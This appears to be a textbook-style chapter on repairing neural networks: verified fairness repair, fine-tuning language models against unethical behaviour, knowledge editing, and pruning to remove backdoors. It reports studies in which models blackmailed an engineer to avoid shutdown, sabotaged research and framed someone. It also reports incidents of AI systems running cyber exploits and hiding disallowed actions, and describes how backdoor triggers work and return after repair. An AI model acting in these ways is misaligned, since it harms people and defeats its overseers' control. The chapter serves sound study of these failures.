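PROF calculates a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value that hold for the entire group, instead of testing the group's members one by one. It first trains the earlier layers to tighten these bounds, then changes the last layer by the smallest amount that keeps the output on one side of the decision threshold.

Loose limits on the neurons' values would force unnecessarily large weight changes. In Ma and colleagues' example, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and the neurons h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14. Treating them as independent gives a minimum output of −1.8, but no input makes both reach 14 at once, and the true minimum is −0.6. To keep the output from going negative, limits that treat the neurons as independent require changing each weight by about 0.064. PROF's tighter limits account for the connection between the neurons and require a change of about 0.049.

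Ma and colleagues tested PROF on four datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, in nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each repair set had 100 people. PROF removed all unfair decisions from the groups around these people, as its proof guarantees. On average, the share of people who could receive a different decision fell from 10.56% to 0.43% in the full datasets, and from 4.79% to 0.33% among 100,000 randomly generated inputs. Both results were measured outside the repair set, so the proof does not cover them. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average.

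The simplest method compared with PROF was fine-tuning on the same data with the protected attribute flipped and the label unchanged. It reduced unfairness by 60.91% on the full datasets and 60.27% on the random inputs, and lowered accuracy slightly less than PROF did. But it was unreliable, because on the German credit data it increased the share of people open to unfair decisions based on gender from 2.60% to 4.30%, and one testing tool found 5.8 times as many unfair cases after the repair as before. CARE, the causal method of Sun and colleagues, did no better than fine-tuning on average, reducing unfairness by 56.99% on the full datasets and 27.24% on the random inputs.

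### The limits of the specification

A proof holds only for the property in the specification. The safety rule for the collision-avoidance network covers a five-dimensional region, but Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof covers only ten two-dimensional slices of it, and the 290 violations that remained in their test lay outside those slices. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines repair as changing at most k parameters so that every input in a set A produces an output in a set B. This definition constrains the network's behavior on inputs outside A only indirectly, through the limit on k.

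The weights in a repair's proof may differ from those in the finished network. According to Wurm, repair programs search over continuous values and then round them, and the continuous and rounded versions of the problem fall into different complexity classes. A proof for the unrounded weights does not automatically hold for the rounded ones.

None of these methods uses a causal model to find the reason for a failure. For the first faulty engine, a linear programme that minimises the sum of absolute changes to the weights would change only the weight on the load, because the load is the largest of the three inputs. The "load only" row in the first table shows the result. The prediction for that engine is provably correct, but the weight on the sensor is still 0.5, and the errors on the two fleets are 2.90 and 2.80.

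An engineer who knows that the sensor is the problem can write that into the specification, for instance by requiring that the prediction stay the same when only the voltage changes. Any repair that satisfies this requirement must set the sensor's weight to zero. PROF's specification similarly names the attributes that should not affect the prediction. But it changes those attributes while holding the others fixed, whereas an intervention in a structural causal model also changes whatever they affect. If gender affects how many hours a week people can work, do(gender = male) would change the hours too. A network that used short hours as a substitute for gender could therefore satisfy PROF's specification, with a complete proof.

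## Fine-tuning a language model to stop a bad behaviour

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Its failures are often tendencies, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, which can appear in any number of conversations. A repair set contains only a tiny sample of those conversations, so a correction is of little use unless it generalises to the others.

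### Examples and rewards

Developers have two main ways to correct a tendency. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect situations like those in which the model failed and pair each with the response they want. If x is a prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the wanted response, the error is

- −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training therefore raises the probability of each wanted token, given the prompt and the wanted tokens before it.

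In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward r(x, y) over the training prompts x and the generated responses y. If the model behaves badly in 20 of 100 responses to a prompt, those 20 receive a low reward and become rarer. A kind of response that the model never generates during training is never scored.

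As with a classifier, both objectives measure behaviour only on the training prompts. A correction can still generalise in any of the four senses described earlier: it can extend to new cases of the same failure, to other kinds of failure or to a new domain, or it can persist through further training.

### Training on situations like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic dealt with unethical behaviour in its Claude models. Researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could act through software tools, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

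The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the AI always avoided the unethical option. The rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15%, so the training had barely generalised to new cases of the same failure.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. In these responses, the AI also avoided the unethical option, but it more often discussed the ethical reasons for doing so. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

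This repair almost eliminated the bad behaviour on the original test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test was likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". They also warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals it.

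Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

### Advice, documents and stories

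The researchers also tried data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a considered answer. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma itself.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct action | 30 million | 15% |
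| Similar dilemmas, correct action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on the audits, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document explaining how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the advice format alone was not enough. The researchers think the rewritten answers worked because they teach ethical reasoning, but their experiment does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other qualities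 the rewriting may have improved.

In another set of experiments, they began with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary assistant training. When they used a large collection of documents and stories, the rate on the blackmail test fell from 65% to 19%. This result comes from one test and a different starting model, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.

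Adding about 12,000 stories to the training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues wrote them to show an AI handling self-criticism and setting boundaries, but they don't know which qualities of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

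### From chat to tool use

The original failure occurred partly because nearly all the data Anthropic used to teach the Claude 4 models harmless behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once models acted through tools.

To test a simple remedy, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing training conversations, leaving the user's harmful request unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the request, mixing in these conversations produced a small but significant improvement in how quickly reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas.

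One explanation is that the absence of tools was a spurious feature. In the original data, tools were absent from almost every situation that called for refusing, although their absence has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. Adding irrelevant tools weakens that association, much as balancing the backgrounds did for the car classifier. Kutasov and colleagues conclude more generally that varied data improves generalisation. Their experiment changed the tools and the instructions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

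### Further training

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the corrections lasted by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. One version had received only generic fine-tuning, while the other three had also been trained on the constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage, and the rate of misbehaviour continued to fall.

This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which is the kind of further training least likely to undo the correction. Long training on programming tasks, for example, would be a harder test. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never took the unethical option in the dilemma tests, so the methods are at least compatible with full-scale training. But those models also received many other improvements.

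### Better data without a causal model

Kutasov and colleagues investigated three possible causes of the bad behaviour. Anthropic's behavioural training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. Safety training might also have left a gap, in which the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about hostile AIs.

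They favour the third explanation because better safety data helped. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, even in the version with only generic fine-tuning, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused it. But the reinforcement learning included only harmlessness tasks, so this result is weak evidence about training for other abilities. The success of the stories about well-behaved AIs does not establish the cause either, because such stories might help whatever the cause is.

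The researchers investigated causes by ordinary experiment, changing one part of the training and observing the effect. They did not write down a structural causal model or measure the causal effects of neurons. The repairs that generalised well used the same gradient training as those that generalised badly, but different data. Vares and Johnson's contrast between correlational and causal methods does not explain why some repairs generalised better, because all of them would count as conventional fine-tuning.

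### Ten failures in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested conventional training more widely in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and social bias, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed and tested training methods over many rounds, each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

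Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

- (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 50%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would have a geometric mean of zero, but an ordinary average of 60%. Using the geometric mean discourages fixes that work on only one kind of test.

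For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks differed more than others from what the agents had used. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the unseen benchmark tested the model in a new setting, with tools. For power seeking, it was more games from a collection the agents had already used. The best methods also reduced the targeted behaviour in nearly all the audits, in which another AI invents scenarios and converses with the model for one to five turns.

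When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on one narrow kind of situation can produce an excellent score but little other improvement. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger when Chen and colleagues used them to retrain those models. This shows that the methods transfer to larger models, but not that a repaired model will behave well in a new domain.

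Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. This selection affects the results on the unseen benchmark less, since the agents never received scores on it.

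After the repairs, all ten models scored lower on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but with only 200 test prompts, they could count a fall as clear only if it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Each fall is within the margin of error on its own. Falls in all ten models are hard to put down to chance, although the results aren't independent because the models all answered the same prompts.

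The approach also worked on a much stronger model. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and training on about 2,400 examples brought its score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The agents optimised for this same audit, so the result is not evidence that the repair generalises to an unseen test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

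### How often alignment training generalises

These successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not really contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who describe the methods that worked best after many attempts, several of which did not generalize.

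Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents reports that audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. This weakens the case for relying on audits to measure whether a correction generalises, since a model can pass them and still fail seriously in use.

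The same assessment provides some support for ordinary training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased from one production model to the next, and it tentatively credits updated training environments. If that is right, ordinary training reduced part of the problem even though Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

### The thin-layer account

Fine-tuning may correct a behaviour so narrowly because it usually leaves a model's existing abilities in place and adds a small transformation on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, and call the transformation a wrapper. If f is an existing ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

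In one experiment on small models, researchers took a model that had learned to count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count the b's. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. For a string with two a's and three b's, this gives the correct answer, 3. For a string with one a and four b's, it gives 2 instead of 4.

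Models with little earlier practice at counting b's learned such a shortcut, and they failed on strings without the fixed difference. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability to count a's. A linear readout of the intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's. This closely matches the critics' description of a repair that fits its data through a spurious feature and leaves the old mechanism intact.

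Models learned to count b's properly if their earlier training had included that task more often and their fine-tuning data contained some exceptions to the fixed difference. A higher learning rate could also alter the underlying computation when the spurious feature was absent. Fine-tuning therefore produces a wrapper under some conditions but not others.

Jain and colleagues also took models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Most of the models had never fully stopped, so the fairest comparison is between a control model whose original training contained no twists and the two fine-tuned models that matched it, with twists in only 12% of their stories. Both fine-tuned models relearned to write twists faster than the control, so fine-tuning had not fully removed the ability. After 30 steps of the new training,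 they reached 56% and 44%, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, and the control reached 44%.

More recent results fit the account only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its safety training may have been tied to that name, with older patterns remaining underneath. But a wrapper tied to the form of the training data would not explain why training a model to give advice in a chat changed what it did with tools, or why that kind of improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

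Part of the difficulty is that Jain and colleagues studied abilities, while Kutasov and colleagues measured which actions a model takes. A model may still be able to write a blackmail message but rarely do so. A behavioural repair depends mainly on how widely the change applies, and a thin layer could in principle apply everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues did not search their models for wrappers, so we can't tell from their results whether the better data produced a deeper change or a thin one with broader effects.

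### Corrected facts and their consequences

Factual errors test generalisation more sharply, because logic determines which other answers should change. Model editing aims to replace one fact in a model without retraining it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. If an edit changes his team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, but its answers about unrelated facts should not.

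The benchmark contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of check. Some checks cover facts that should change. For instance, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling, and the edit should hold when a question uses Prince's full name. Other checks cover facts that should stay the same, such as Prince's mother and existing siblings.

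Three editing methods, tested on five language models, usually changed the target fact but often failed to change its consequences. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best, which suggests that the models could infer many of the consequences when the prompt included the fact. Changing the weights corrected the answer to one question without making the fact as usable for answering others.

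Even the success on the target fact came partly from how researchers measured it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that three open models had answered wrongly. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the tests common in earlier work, but only 38.9% of the time on average when the models had to answer as they would in normal use.

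Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer before asking for the next one. Suppose a model gets each token of a four-token answer right 90% of the time when the previous tokens are right. It scores 90% under teacher forcing, but when it writes the whole answer itself, it gets all four tokens right only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. Earlier tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the score of one method, GRACE, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% under realistic conditions, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

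In the realistic test, a version of plain fine-tuning did about as well as the specialised methods. It had the highest success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat, at 61.1%, and nearly matched the best method on Mistral-7b. On Llama-3-8b it reached 56.0%, compared with 69.1% for ROME, a method that first tries to locate the weights that store a fact.

All these figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. A developer maintaining a model would make corrections one after another. When edits were made this way, the average success rate fell to about 10% after only 1,000 edits. Fu and Li's observation that new repairs can undo old ones applies here. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested models released between 2023 and 2024, and newer models or methods may retain more edits.

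## Weight pruning: removing parts that seem to carry the fault

Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that seem most likely to carry the fault, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights by training on examples. Pruning alone can do harm, as it did in the engine example, so the engineer usually fine-tunes what remains of the network to recover lost accuracy.

Most tests of pruning as a repair use backdoors. Researchers plant these faults themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure how often it still works after the repair. They assume that the engineer repairing the network does not know the trigger and has only the network and some clean inputs.

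### Removing idle neurons

Earlier researchers had noticed that a trigger tends to activate neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, based a pruning rule on this observation. The engineer runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average output, and then removes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average. After each removal, the engineer measures accuracy on clean inputs, and stops once it has fallen too far.

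At first, the removed neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. Pruning then reaches neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the backdoor weakens. Eventually it reaches neurons necessary for accuracy on clean inputs, and the engineer stops when that accuracy falls.

Suppose the last hidden layer of a traffic sign classifier has four neurons. The first three detect stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, respectively. Each outputs 1 for its own sign and 0 for the others, and adds its output to the score for that class. The fourth responds only to a sticky note, the attacker's trigger, and adds three times its output to the score for "speed limit". A stop sign with a note on it scores 1 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", so the classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign. The note neuron's average output on clean photographs is zero, so the rule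 removes it first, which eliminates the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors remained effective until pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

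A neuron that serves a rare class also has a low average output, so the rule can remove it along with the harmful and useless ones. If warning signs make up 2% of the clean photographs, the warning neuron averages 0.02 and is the next to be removed after the note neuron. The classifier then fails on every warning sign, but overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which is within the allowed loss. Without the trigger, the engineer cannot tell that the backdoor is already gone, and so does not know to stop before removing the warning neuron.

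### When harmful and useful behaviour share neurons

A backdoor can use the same neurons that the network uses for clean inputs. In the traffic sign example, the speed-limit neuron could output 1 for a speed-limit sign and 3 for a sticky note. No neuron would then be idle on clean photographs, and removing the speed-limit neuron would destroy both the backdoor and the ability to recognise speed-limit signs.

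Liu and colleagues built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, and the pruning rule failed on them. In face recognition, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In speech recognition, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with a 4% drop for an ordinary backdoor.

They therefore combined pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, and called the combination fine-pruning. Gradient descent does not change the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on every training input, so fine-tuning alone should leave intact any neuron that responds only to the trigger. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning can then alter the ones that respond to both clean inputs and the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates. For traffic signs, the attacker only wants some wrong answer, so the rate is the share of clean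 accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

| Network | Backdoor neurons | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Separate | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

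Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every case, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. But the explanation only partly fits the results. Fine-tuning alone removed the separate backdoor from the face network, where it should have had no effect, and left more than half of the shared backdoor in the speech network, where it should have worked.

### Removing sensitive neurons

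Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are easy to switch on, whether or not they are idle. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. It chooses δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximize the network's error on clean images. Under these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a normal network, and most of their errors assigned the attacker's chosen label, even though no image contained the trigger.

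For example, on a clean stop sign, the sticky note neuron's weighted inputs might add up to 1.0 and its bias might be −1.2, giving a sum of −0.2 and an output of zero. If ε is 0.4, the method can raise the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, which makes the sum 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68. The neuron then adds about 2 to the score for "speed limit", and the classifier misreads the clean sign. If the stop-sign neuron has no bias, changing its weights by up to 40% only moves its output between 0.6 and 1.4, which alone would not change the classifier's answer.

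To decide what to remove, ANP gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights w, and looks for the masks that achieve

- min over m of [ α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

where L is the error on clean images, b stands for the biases and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, while the second penalises masks that leave it easy to disturb. Neurons whose mask ends below 0.2 are removed, and the others keep their original weights. Because a ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, a few hundred clean images are enough to set the masks.

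Wu and Wang compared ANP with other repairs on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images and six kinds of backdoor. The table gives averages over the six.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 |

Fine-pruning did worst against a trigger that blends a random pattern into the whole image. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time after fine-pruning, but only 0.5% of the time after ANP.

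ANP still depends on harmful neurons being more sensitive than useful ones. Normal networks also have some sensitive neurons, and a stronger search finds more of them. With ε at 0.4, ANP removed 233 neurons when it used a one-step search for the worst changes, and the attack then succeeded 0.5% of the time. With a ten-step search, it removed 296 neurons, but the attack succeeded 31% of the time. Wu and Wang explain that so many neurons looked suspicious that ANP could no longer pick out the ones behind the backdoor. An engineer who does not know the trigger would not notice the failure, because accuracy on clean images was slightly higher after the ten-step search. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known backdoor, and found that these settings also worked on other backdoors.

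Pruning has worked less well outside image classification. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes pruning language models that classify text as positive or negative, where the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. Accuracy stayed above 91%, but the trigger still flipped 28% to 36% of the labels. Ordinary text also varies in structure and style, so these triggers may well share neurons with useful behaviour. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), the attack on a model that generates molecules still succeeded 67% of the time after fine-pruning removed 20% of the neurons. Removing 30% lowered the rate to 54%, but the share of valid molecules fell from 97% to 86%.

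These repairs also need clean data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes that removing backdoors reliably still depends heavily on having enough suitable data.

### Whether a removed backdoor stays removed

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what made it work. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by giving repaired image classifiers a little more training designed to restore the backdoor. The backdoor came back after every practical repair method they tried. Attack success recovered to about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after a leading fine-tuning method. The same training did not create a backdoor in networks that had never had one, so the repaired networks must have kept part of the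 old backdoor.

One repair that did last is what Min and colleagues call exact purification, in which an engineer who knows the trigger fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled images that contain it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after the further training. Engineers rarely know the trigger, so the method is mainly a benchmark. But it is ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that gradient training can remove the fault and that the other repairs failed to last because they were done without enough information about it.

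Min and colleagues averaged the weights of repaired networks with those of the original in varying proportions. For most repairs, the backdoor worked on more than 20% of triggered images when the mixture was about half original. After exact purification, it worked on 2% or less at that point, and began to return only when the mixture was over 80% original. Most repairs therefore move the weights only just far enough from the original to pass the test. Min and colleagues' own method reconstructs an approximate trigger and pushes the weights further from the original during fine-tuning. With this method, attack success on the same ResNet-18 was 2.2% after the repair and 4.6% after the further training.

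*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports similar results for pruning but less favourable ones for Min and colleagues' method. ANP and another pruning method, RNP, gave only superficial safety in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Min and colleagues' method held against some conventional backdoors but not against several others. The paper's own method, based on fine-tuning, kept attack success at 12.5% on average after attempts to restore the backdoors.

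*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The backdoor returned easily after fine-pruning and after a second pruning method, but much more slowly after a repair that removes certain directions from the weights. Each direction can involve many neurons. According to the paper, this suggests that pruning suppresses the behaviour without removing the structure in the weights that supports it.

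This evidence supports the critics' argument that a repair can leave the cause of a failure in place. However, in all these tests researchers deliberately tried to restore the backdoor, so the results do not show that ordinary updates on clean data would restore it.

### Classes and groups that lose accuracy

Most research on the side effects of pruning concerns compression, in which engineers shrink a network to save memory and computing time. They remove the parts that seem to matter least overall and try to keep the network's behaviour unchanged, whereas a repair is meant to change the behaviour by removing the parts suspected of causing one fault. Compression also often removes more than half of the weights, while ANP removed about 5% of the neurons in the example above, so a repair may do less damage than compression does.

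Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-50 in stages during training on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and counted how many of the 1,000 classes changed in accuracy by significantly more or less than the average.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
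| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance, so the result for 30% pruning means little. Heavier pruning affected far more classes than chance would explain. Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and fell on fewer classes.

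Hooker and colleagues also looked for images that the pruned networks usually classified differently from the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. They were hard even for an unpruned network, which got only 40% of them right. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. They also found several objects in 59% of these images, compared with 40% of the others. Part of the measured damage is therefore disagreement about images with no clear right answer.

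The harm is easier to interpret when it affects groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rates after pruning in this table are calculated from the relative change they report in each group's errors.

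| Group | Wrongly labelled blond, before → after | Blond hair missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Older men | 1.1% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

After pruning, the share wrongly labelled blond rose by half for men and doubled for older men, but rose by only 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues connect this to the training data, in which blond men make up 0.85% of the pictures and blond women 14%. They conclude that pruning preserves average performance but makes networks worse on rare cases. However, the share of blond people the networks missed rose more for women than for men, so which sex is affected more depends on the kind of error. Overall errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes and by about 49% for older men, the largest relative increase.

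Evidence from speech recognition is also mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) measures errors after removing layers from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The unpruned model got 27.2% of words wrong for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. With four layers removed, the rates were 34.3% and 16.3%. The gap grew from 13.5 to 18 points, but the ratio between the two rates barely changed. Between poorer and wealthier speakers, the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.24 after deeper pruning, because errors rose proportionally more for wealthier speakers. *Less Is More?* (2025) finds that in language models that summarise opinions, fairness after pruning depends more on the pruning method than on the data used to guide it.

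Wu and Wang's comparison of backdoor repairs reports only average accuracy, which could hide a repair that ruined accuracy on one small class. The idle-neuron rule particularly risks this damage because it removes most of a layer and ranks neurons by how often clean inputs activate them.

### Pruned networks on shifted data

Pruned networks can match the original on ordinary test data but do worse under distribution shift. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, networks with 90% of their weights removed were 40% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned ones on images with one kind of added noise, but only 8% less accurate on images with changed brightness.

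In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a network they could prune before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They alternated pruning and retraining, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. The table gives results for removing the smallest weights.

| Network | Training data | Removable, ordinary images | Removable, corrupted images |
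|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 85% | 67% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 81% |
| WRN-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 96% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 86% | 64% |

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. For some kinds of noise, the removable share of ResNet-20 was close to zero, so almost any pruning did harm. The comparison between VGG-16 and WRN-16-8 also shows that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to how much can be pruned, since by that measure both networks seemed able to lose 98% of their weights.

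Liebenwein and colleagues then added some of the corruptions to the retraining data. This recovered much of the loss, even on corruptions left out of training, although these were of the same general types as the ones included. The researchers advise against any pruning if unexpected shifts are possible, and recommend pruning fully only if the engineer can anticipate every shift.

In another experiment, they kept only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network's prediction and showed the result to other networks. Pruned versions of the original still made confident predictions, but a separately trained network did not. Pruning for compression therefore seems to preserve the features a network relies on, presumably including any spurious ones.

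### Pruning that improves robustness

Some pruned networks handle distribution shift better than the originals. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. The two traditional methods, which remove small weights during or after training, lowered accuracy on corrupted images, as earlier researchers had found. The other four raised it and kept similar accuracy on ordinary images.

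Those four methods build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small one that can learn the task equally well. Two of them repeatedly train the network, prune it and restart the training schedule, and one of these also resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The other two start from random weights and, instead of training them in the usual way, use the training data only to decide which connections to keep. One of these also reduces each weight to one of two values. All four gave the largest gains on corrupted images, but sometimes had slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

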